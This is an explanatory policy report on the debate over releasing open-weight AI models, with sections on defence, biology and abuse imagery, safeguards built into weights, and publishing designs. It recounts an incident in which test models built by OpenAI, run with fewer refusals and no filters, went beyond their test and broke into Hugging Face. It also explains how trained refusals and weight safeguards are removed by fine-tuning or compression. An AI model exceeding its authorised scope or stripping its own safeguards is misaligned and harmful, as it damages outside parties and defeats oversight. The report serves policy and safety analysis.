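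Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need these models more than attackers do. Their best-known statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of July 24, 2026. It came a week after Kimi K3's launch, when US officials were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and the security firm CrowdStrike were among its many signatories. They acknowledged that nobody can take weights back after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their argument on security has four premises:

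1. Attackers already use advanced AI.
2. To detect, simulate and respond to attacks, defenders need models of comparable ability.
3. Open weights give many more defenders such models, and let many teams find and repair flaws.
4. Keeping advanced AI closed is not safe in itself, because closed models can suffer breaches, misuse and faults that outsiders cannot detect.

From these they conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, and that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety.

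Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, within days. Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control, and said that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban, and argued that stopping US businesses from using these models would do nothing about criminals. He rejected the idea that broad access must help defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release and to use the results to settle the question.

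The first premise is true, but attackers' abilities also depend on what developers release. Defenders need a stronger model partly because attackers have one, and publishing the weights gives both sides the same model. The signatories therefore also need the premise that equal access leaves defenders better off overall.

For software, there are good reasons to believe that AI will help defenders more than attackers, at least over several years. The owner of a program can search its code for flaws before selling it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. An attacker who wants to keep using a flaw has to hope that no defender finds it. Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it lets them remove large numbers of bugs. Over a few weeks, attackers can have the advantage, as the Firefox tests showed, because they can act at once while a defender has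 to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and deliver it to millions of machines.

The third premise is truer of some defenders than others. A bank with its own security team can start using a downloaded model the same day. A village school or a small clinic has nobody to run one, so it depends on its suppliers to find and fix flaws. Those suppliers could also do this with a closed model. Many small attackers lack expertise too, but they can use ready-made criminal software written by more skilled people.

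Both sides have money at stake. Chip makers and cloud companies that gain from open models signed the letter, as did Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI. Lawfare observes that free models undermine the business of America's leading AI companies, and cites a source "close to the Trump administration" who told Axios that those companies or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. Amodei denies this about Anthropic, and one anonymous source is weak evidence. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. OpenAI also signed the letter, which is hard to explain by financial interest alone because it earns most of its money from closed models.

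An earlier Lawfare column, by contrast, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, putting less effort into restricting models and more into securing their own systems and those of private companies. This is sound advice whatever developers decide about their weights, because attackers will eventually have such models. But the timing still matters. If securing a country's systems takes three years, a government has good reason to want capable open models to arrive later.

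### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident that month tested several of these premises. Hugging Face disclosed in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, said it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. To measure their maximum capability, it had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters applied to customers' requests. The models then went well beyond the test.

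This was the attack that Hugging Face's staff analysed with GLM-5.2 after American closed models refused to help.

The incident strongly supports the claim that keeping a model's weights private does not by itself make it safe. The models that harmed another company were running on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI had never published their weights, so no rule about releasing weights would have prevented the harm.

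The Hugging Face case gives less support to the idea that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. GLM-5.2 was well behind GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests, and the intruding models were newer than GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.2 was good enough to read records of an attack. Hugging Face mainly needed a model that would not refuse the task. OpenAI or Anthropic could meet that need without publishing model weights, by checking the identity of security teams in advance and giving them versions with fewer refusals, and both companies now offer some organisations such access. But a team that has not registered before an attack may not have time to do so during one, whereas it can download an open model immediately. Running an open model also lets the team keep the records on its own machines, which matters if they contain passwords or customers' data.

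A single case cannot establish Delangue's broader claim about fending off millions of attacks, partly because Hugging Face employs many AI specialists who know how to run a large model. The incident also provides no evidence about how much open weights help attackers, since this attacker did not use them.

### Why biology may be different

Biology is Amodei's main example of an area where attackers may have the advantage. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case. Software companies can send a fix to a billion devices in a week, but a health service has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. A five-month lead, which gives browser makers time to fix many flaws, would be too short to protect people against such a weapon.

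Experience is also a poorer guide to biological risk than to cyber risk. Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can see whether a new model makes them more common and respond if it does. Biological attacks are extremely rare, and the worst could kill millions. Waiting a month to see whether anything happens, as Lambert did with GLM-5.3, would reveal almost nothing about the risk of such an attack.

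A biological attacker needs equipment, materials and manual skills that people learn slowly, as well as information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. Today's models are also much stronger than the mid-2025 models used in the trial. The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice.

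OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk directly before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The altered gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly above existing open models in biology. These results were a good reason to think that the release would add little risk, but the comparison was with the open models of 2025, and open models have become much more capable since then.

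In CAISI's more recent assessment, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not measure the quality of the help. However, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's general ability as level with GPT-5.2's, and by then OpenAI had been adding special biological safeguards to its leading models for months as a precaution. If the precaution was justified for GPT-5.2, an open model of similar ability without comparable safeguards deserves the same concern, unless it is weaker at biology than at other subjects.

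Nobody has shown that open models have made a biological attack more likely, and laboratory work remains a serious obstacle. But a developer who underestimates the biological risk could contribute to a pandemic and would be unable to withdraw the model, whereas the same mistake about hacking would probably cause a few months of damage. It is therefore reasonable to ask for stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model with advanced biological skills than before publishing one that is good at finding bugs.

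### Sexual abuse imagery

Open models already cause considerable harm when people use them to make abusive sexual images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, examined about 11,000 AI-generated images from a single dark-web forum and judged almost 3,000 of them criminal. The makers of such images relied largely on freely available image generators, which they could run at home without any company seeing the results. Others have used the same kind of software to make sexual images of real women and girls from ordinary photographs. Kapoor and colleagues considered the added risk from open models substantial in this area, although they found the evidence on most other misuse too thin.

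Closed services can also cause this harm. In January 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, until public anger and regulators' inquiries led the company to restrict it. xAI could change the service for all its users at once. The developers of the early open image generators trained later versions on data with less sexual material, but people kept using and modifying the old ones.

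## Safeguards that stay in the model after release

The filters, logs and account bans around a hosted model are not part of its weights, so people who download the weights get none of them. Developers can publish their filters too, which may be useful to a hospital or a hosting company. But anyone who has the model can easily switch the filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

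After release, the only safeguards that apply to every user are those trained into the weights. For most models, these are refusals. People can remove trained refusals cheaply, and Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models with their refusals removed. Refusals are easy to remove because post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place.

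A longer-lasting safeguard has to limit what the model knows or make its weights hard to retrain. Researchers call a change to a released model "tampering" if it removes safeguards or adds harmful abilities, even unintentionally. No safeguard survives unlimited further training on unlimited data, so Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make tampering too burdensome for most people.

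### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

A model can't provide information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents on biology relevant to weapons. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AISI.

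The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched all the training text for technical terms that a Llama model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could check the remaining documents and let the harmless ones through. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

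In the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed all the documents the keyword search had caught, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final stage, they again removed everything caught for one version, but for a milder version they used the classifier and removed about half as much. The filtering also removed plenty of harmless biology, which the researchers accepted in order to miss as little dangerous material as possible.

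To test the models' knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not decline.

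The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing risky biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of it over about 10,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. The models substantially resisted this training, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

The ten-thousand-step run took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training text would be harder to get than chips. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons would need rarer expertise. If the researchers are right, filtering hinders an amateur far more than a state laboratory, which employs people who could write the text and need the model's help less.

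A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. A person could read the same paper, which limits the added danger. But experts search the literature better than beginners do, and models may too. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

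The experiment was also limited because the models were weaker than others of their size and had no training as chatbots, and because multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan an experiment or fix a failing one. The team also trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biology, so that they would learn errors as well as lack the facts. This often raised their scores, possibly because the documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

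### Training a finished model to resist changes

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. One alternative is circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. It adds low-rank corrections like those people use to fine-tune models with limited computing resources. On harmless text, the corrections leave the model's internal activity nearly unchanged. On risky text, they push it at right angles to its original direction, which should scramble the information that the rest of the model needs.

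Other methods simulate an attacker during training. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on risky material and measures how much it has learned. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats this many times. In simplified form, the program looks for weights $w$ that make this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{general}}(w) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{risky}}(a(w))\big]$$

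Here $L_{\text{general}}$ is the model's loss on ordinary text, $a(w)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$, and $L_{\text{risky}}$ is the loss on risky material, which the developer wants to keep high. $\lambda$ sets how much resistance matters compared with general ability. The average covers only the attacks the developer simulated, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

According to Casper and colleagues, research on new defences often reports resistance to thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

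Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody changed the weights. It even stopped models from answering when the researchers supplied the relevant abstract, which filtering could not do. But it quickly failed under fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that adapted such a model to its own paperwork might remove the safeguard without knowing. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of risky biology after the same fine-tuning.

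O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by combining filtering with circuit breaking, but none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents.

### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

A developer that filters virology out of its training data has to train a second model if it also wants one that knows virology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Most of the team works at the software company AE Studio. Two co-authors are from Anthropic, and an independent researcher also contributed.

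Each layer of a language model contains a large block of weights that transforms the numbers passing through it. GRAM places several much smaller blocks, or modules, beside the large one, with one module for each risky subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The numbers entering the layer are $h_{\text{in}}$, the large block is $E_1$, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if a block is on and 0 if it is off, and the large block is always on. Training then directs each subject to its own module:

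1. The developer labels the training text by subject.
2. On virology text, the large block and the virology module both run. The training program always updates the module but updates the rest of the model only part of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
3. On ordinary text, the program updates the main model. Now and then it also switches on a random module, so that the main model learns to work with or without it.
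4. The developer switches off or deletes the virology module in any version that should not have the knowledge.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers compared GRAM with five separate models trained on differently filtered data. GRAM nearly matched them in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost, using a fifth of the training compute. Adding the subjects afterwards as low-rank corrections worked about as well, but the corrections interfered with one another when several were on at once.

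The removed knowledge was also harder to restore than with a method that tries to erase it after training. But the researchers fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*, so their result is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could restore.

GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing, as they would be in any real collection of web text. Roland and colleagues found that, with half the data unlabelled, a model trained with GRAM predicted text on a removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The figure for filtering was 85%, and lower figures mean better removal. The researchers' explanation is that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly changes that module too. Much of what helps a model predict a scientific paper is ordinary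 English, so the 60% figure does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology.

In tests of models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the removal was more complete in larger models. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is 560 times larger than the biggest model tested. Nobody yet knows whether post-training would preserve the separation. The method would also complicate an already difficult training process.

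For a developer that wants to publish only one version, GRAM has little advantage over filtering apart from its tolerance of bad labels. It is more useful to a company that wants to publish the weights without the virology module and sell the complete model to vetted laboratories. It would also suit a company like Anthropic, which already offers some abilities only to selected customers and does not have to publish its weights.

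### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

During post-training, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot AI traced this to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. In October 2026, it removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on a test of its own. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

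| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled K3.1 Pro's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and a model that solves four in five such tasks is still very good at hacking. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training K3, so removing the data could not take away what K3 had already learned. The figures describe the model as Moonshot released it, and someone who put security tasks back into its training might recover some of the lost performance.

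Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the safeguard, which few developers do. The company said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is relative, so it rises whenever a closed developer releases something stronger. It allows an open model to have a dangerous ability because another company already sells it, even though that company also filters requests and bans users. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive, because export controls that China had proposed a week earlier would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities.

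AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports an outside evaluation of the released model. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, the first time an open-weight model had reached that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 five months before Kimi's weights came out, a gap consistent with AISI's July estimate of four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed behind the best closed models, as Moonshot had promised, but its release still put a very capable hacking model in public hands.

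### Why biology may be easier to remove than hacking

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* than at Moonshot, partly because O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining. The filtered subjects also differed. Relatively few documents contain a fact as precise as which mutations help a particular virus spread between mammals, and if a developer removes those documents, a model has little from which to work it out.

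Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. To repair a program, a model may have to read unfamiliar code, notice that a length check is missing and work out what happens when the input is too long. An attacker does the same analysis, then exploits the flaw instead of fixing it. Deleting articles about exploits from the training data removes known tricks and terminology, but a developer can't remove the underlying skill without making the model a worse programmer. A coding model can also rediscover techniques nobody taught it by running a program, seeing it fail and trying again, whereas ideas about biological viruses can't be tested as quickly.

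O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, which sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. A model can insult someone without knowing any rare facts, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise it. Hacking seems to fall between knowledge and propensities, since it needs some specific knowledge and a lot of general skill.

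GRAM's cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. The results therefore don't establish that cybersecurity can be separated.

Filtering is not always easy in biology either. Casper and colleagues cite work in which it failed for narrower scientific topics, and OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was also ineffective. A model trained on most of virology may be able to infer one missing piece. Developers may therefore have to remove a whole field to get rid of its dangerous part, and users who wanted the rest would lose it too.

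### Problems that remain unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern whether filtering can work at the scale of a leading model. A list of English keywords won't catch a paper in Chinese or a diagram in a scanned book. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, so a filter that misses one dangerous document in a hundred might be good enough for a small model but useless for a large one. The developer may not discover this until the end of a long, expensive training run. Models can also sometimes infer dangerous information from scattered, harmless-looking texts, so even a perfect filter might not keep them from acquiring it.

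It is also hard to tell whether a safeguard works. Most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of what the model does after tampering, and researchers have no standard set of such tests. Besides fine-tuning models, people compress them, merge them or remove parts of them. These changes can weaken safeguards too, much as compression brought back some of the censorship in R1 1776. Testing every combination of method and setting is impractical, and a defence that works against one may fail against another.

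Even thorough testing of an original model reveals little about the thousands of modified versions that follow, and Hugging Face struggles to find those that break its rules. Researchers are developing ways to recognise a model's ancestry from its weights, or to plant a hidden signature, called a watermark, in the weights before release. Some watermarks instead depend on the software that generates the text, so users can turn them off. Those in the weights last longer, but they must be hard both to remove and to notice. A watermark can't prevent an attack, but it might help investigators identify the model an attacker used.

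Some proposals avoid the problem by withholding part of the model. A developer could keep a few layers on its own computers, so that nobody could run the model without contacting the developer. Attackers can already reconstruct small missing portions of small models, and it is unclear how much harder this is with large ones. Methods for running encrypted models are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of weights. Either approach would take away the independence that draws many users to open weights.

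### The conflict with customisation

A safeguard in the weights applies regardless of who is changing the model or why. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on scientific literature, much of it the kind that a vaccine laboratory might use to adapt a model to its work. Training on 305 million tokens of this text did not make the model competent, which was a success for the researchers but would be a failed project for the laboratory.

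Filtering training data mainly disadvantages people who need the missing subject. A model trained without dangerous virology should be as easy as any other to adapt to Polish or to a company's invoices. Training for tamper resistance could affect more people, because it alters how the weights respond to change and can make the model less fluent in general.

These methods can also hinder changes that users have good reason to make. Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek-R1 to discuss censored subjects because R1 still contained the information. If a developer had filtered the 1989 Tiananmen massacre out of the pretraining data, outsiders would have had to supply the facts themselves. That would be easy for such a well-documented event but much harder for thousands of smaller omissions, which users might never find without the training data or a description of the filter.

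Removing hacking skill also makes a model less useful for defence. AsiaOne reports Moonshot's argument that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders may no longer be able to use K3.1 Pro to confirm the flaws it can no longer exploit. If Moonshot had cut the score to 10%, the model would have been less useful to criminals, but also to a hospital trying to check its twenty-year-old booking system.

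Supplying documents at the time of use can make up for some of this. The vaccine laboratory can give a filtered model its own papers, and the open-book test suggests the model would use them reasonably well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could similarly open a library of sensitive material to trusted users only. A company using GRAM could give such users the missing module.

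If the company hands over the module as a file, a single leak would make it public for good. If it keeps the module on its own computers, the laboratory again depends on a provider, which decides who counts as trustworthy. A laboratory in a country where the company does not offer its service, like those whose virologists Anthropic banned, might do honest work and still never get access.

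## Publishing technical designs without the model

Any developer can read the paper describing GRAM, the modular training method, and use the method without obtaining the researchers' models. Such a paper is a published design, a public account of how to build, train or test a system. Designs include a network's architecture (how its layers connect), the training recipe, tests of a model's abilities and techniques for making it safe.

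Developers cannot recall a design or a model's weights once they are public, but a design is harder to use. Someone with the chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it and have a capable model right away, while someone who reads how its developer trained it still needs engineers, data and a great deal of computing power. A design can stay useful for longer, though, because a good training method can improve future models, whereas better models overtake a released one within months.

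Different parts of a publication also help different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests that a scientific insight mostly helps experts who had almost found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people who could not have written it, and weights help those who could not pay for the training. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

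### The argument for withholding a design

The argument has three premises:

1. The design would give real help to people who would do harm with it.
2. They would not soon find it, or something as good, by themselves.
3. That help outweighs what defenders and critics would gain from publication.

Opponents of secrecy often dispute the second premise by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", presumably because otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. That is a good way for a conference or a government to choose a rule, but it is less convincing for a single company whose rivals will publish regardless, since its silence may achieve very little. Such a company has to estimate how much difference its publication makes, as it would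 when assessing the marginal risk of releasing weights.

The third premise covers more than security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, but accept that these may justify publishing something that makes misuse more likely.

### Why AI may differ from software

Security researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes sense because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, and because a fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically.

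AI misuse often exploits people's habits, which are harder to fix than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People have good reason to trust a familiar voice, and a software update can't change that. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag genuine callers. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a 2003 case in which a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

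Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, to try to show that this secrecy was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many wrongdoers are less capable than these students, and that following a paper is much easier than having the original idea.

Shevlane and Dafoe's examples are mostly fake text and fake voices. Governments now put much of their testing into hacking, where defenders can repair the software flaws, so the contrast with computer security is weaker there than it was in 2020. It is still strong for biology. The industry letter of July 2026, signed by Nvidia and many others, cites open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this kind of borrowing unless someone first shows that the harm in question is as easy to patch as software.

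### Openness and the race between developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries more about competition between laboratories than about criminals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he imagines a leading developer that needs six more months to make a very advanced system safe. If its rivals have the same algorithms and code, they may be only weeks behind, and the developer cannot pause, or add a safety measure that slows its system, without losing its lead to someone less careful. Rivals who build on the same code may also share the same hidden flaws.

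Bostrom still expects openness to be beneficial in the near term. Most science published early will have spread anyway by the time dangerous systems arrive, so a laboratory could start open and become closed later. But a laboratory's promise to share is not credible if it can close whenever it likes.

Openness about safety techniques, by contrast, "seems unambiguously good" to Bostrom, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its ability, which they can measure every day, so outside criticism of safety work is especially useful. Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals, which supports publishing documents that describe a model's intended values, such as Anthropic's constitution.

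One reply is that secrecy helps whoever is ahead, and the leader may use the extra time to entrench itself rather than to be careful. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered the fear of concentrated power justified and noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Another reply is that competitors with the same methods still aren't equal if some have more chips. Bostrom acknowledges this, and DeepSeek's experience supports it. Lawfare cites DeepSeek's own estimate that its V4 model trails the best by three to six months, and a Chinese blogger's report that shortages of computing power and cash kept V4 limited to text. But a lead of three to six months is already too short for the six-month pause in Bostrom's example.

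### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave exam results and described tests for dangerous behaviour. It left out the model's size, architecture, data, training method, hardware and computing power. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing of the two at the time.

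The first premise fails if the harmful actors are criminals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, so no criminal gang could have afforded to use its design. Publishing the design would have helped rival companies and a few governments. On the second premise, Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability within about a year of GPT-4's release, and Meta released one with open weights, Llama 3.1, after sixteen months. Nobody knows how much sooner they would have succeeded with GPT-4's design.

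OpenAI's omissions clearly hindered critics, who could not examine GPT-4's training data or trace the origins of its biases. The omissions make sense as protection for a commercial lead, but there is little evidence that they prevented misuse. Bostrom's argument is a better defence of them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before release, which it might not have done with a rival weeks behind.

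### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the reasoning model o1, which was much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the raw reasoning from users. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The core is an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had first published in 2024:

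1. The model writes 16 answers to a question that has a checkable solution.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

4. It adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive score $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

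Suppose four answers earn a reward of 1 and twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO replaces that model with the group average, which saves a lot of memory.

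DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a base model without showing it any examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To train R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and ran reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1.

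A later, expanded version of the paper puts the cost at $294,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the base model, DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million by DeepSeek's estimate.

### How quickly others reproduced it

DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or many of its settings, so outsiders had to fill the gaps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, surveyed their attempts. Many of the projects fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on reasoning that R1 had written. These are the results for models with 32 billion weights:

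| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small version | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| Light-R1 | about 80,000 | 73.0% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

Among the outside projects in the table, only Light-R1's report describes properly removing test questions from the training data, so the other scores may be somewhat inflated.

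This was fast, but it did not test the published design alone, because these teams could also copy R1's answers. Other teams used reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the effect on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-weight model for less than $30. In February a project called DeepScaleR spent about $4,500 to raise a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on AIME 2024 from about 29% to 43%, though it started from one of DeepSeek's own small models. In March ByteDance reached 50% on the same test with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, slightly better than DeepSeek's result from reinforcement learning on the same model. None of the projects in the survey repeated the process at R1's full size of 671 billion weights.

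The exact algorithm seems to have mattered less than knowing that the approach worked. Of the 15 outside reinforcement learning projects that the survey compares, five used GRPO and three used PPO, which dates from 2017. Most of the rest used modified versions of one or the other. Once people knew that simple rewards for correct answers could teach a model to reason, they had several ways to do it. A developer that hides its method but demonstrates the result may therefore already have revealed the most useful information.

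The reproductions also depended on other people's weights, and nearly all began with a Qwen or DeepSeek model. Only a well-funded laboratory could have used the recipe from scratch, but students could apply it to a good base model that somebody else had released. The risk of publishing a design therefore depends partly on which weights are already public.

Critics also benefited from publication. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes one group that examined the biases in DeepSeek's method, GRPO, and found that it tended to make wrong answers longer. The group then trained a 7-billion-weight model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a record for open models of that type. By 2026, DeepSeek's recipe had become the standard reference for training models to reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

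Such a recipe can help attackers, since a program can check whether an exploit works as easily as it can check a sum. Moonshot traced part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to security tasks in reinforcement learning. But the second premise is far from true here. OpenAI had kept o1's method secret, and DeepSeek worked out an equivalent within four months. Moonshot published a similar approach in the same month as DeepSeek. Keeping R1's recipe private would probably have delayed others by months at most, while considerably harming research.

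### Publishing a safety filter

Guo and colleagues also published the instructions for the filter on DeepSeek's own service. The instructions tell a language model to compare the user's question and R1's answer with a numbered list of standards and name any that the answer breaks. They also tell it to check for role-playing and leading questions that might have tricked R1.

Anyone who hosts R1 can copy this filter. DeepSeek rates R1 as moderately safe without the filter, about the same as GPT-4o, and much safer with it. Critics can also see that the second standard requires answers to comply with local policies and laws, which in China include censorship rules.

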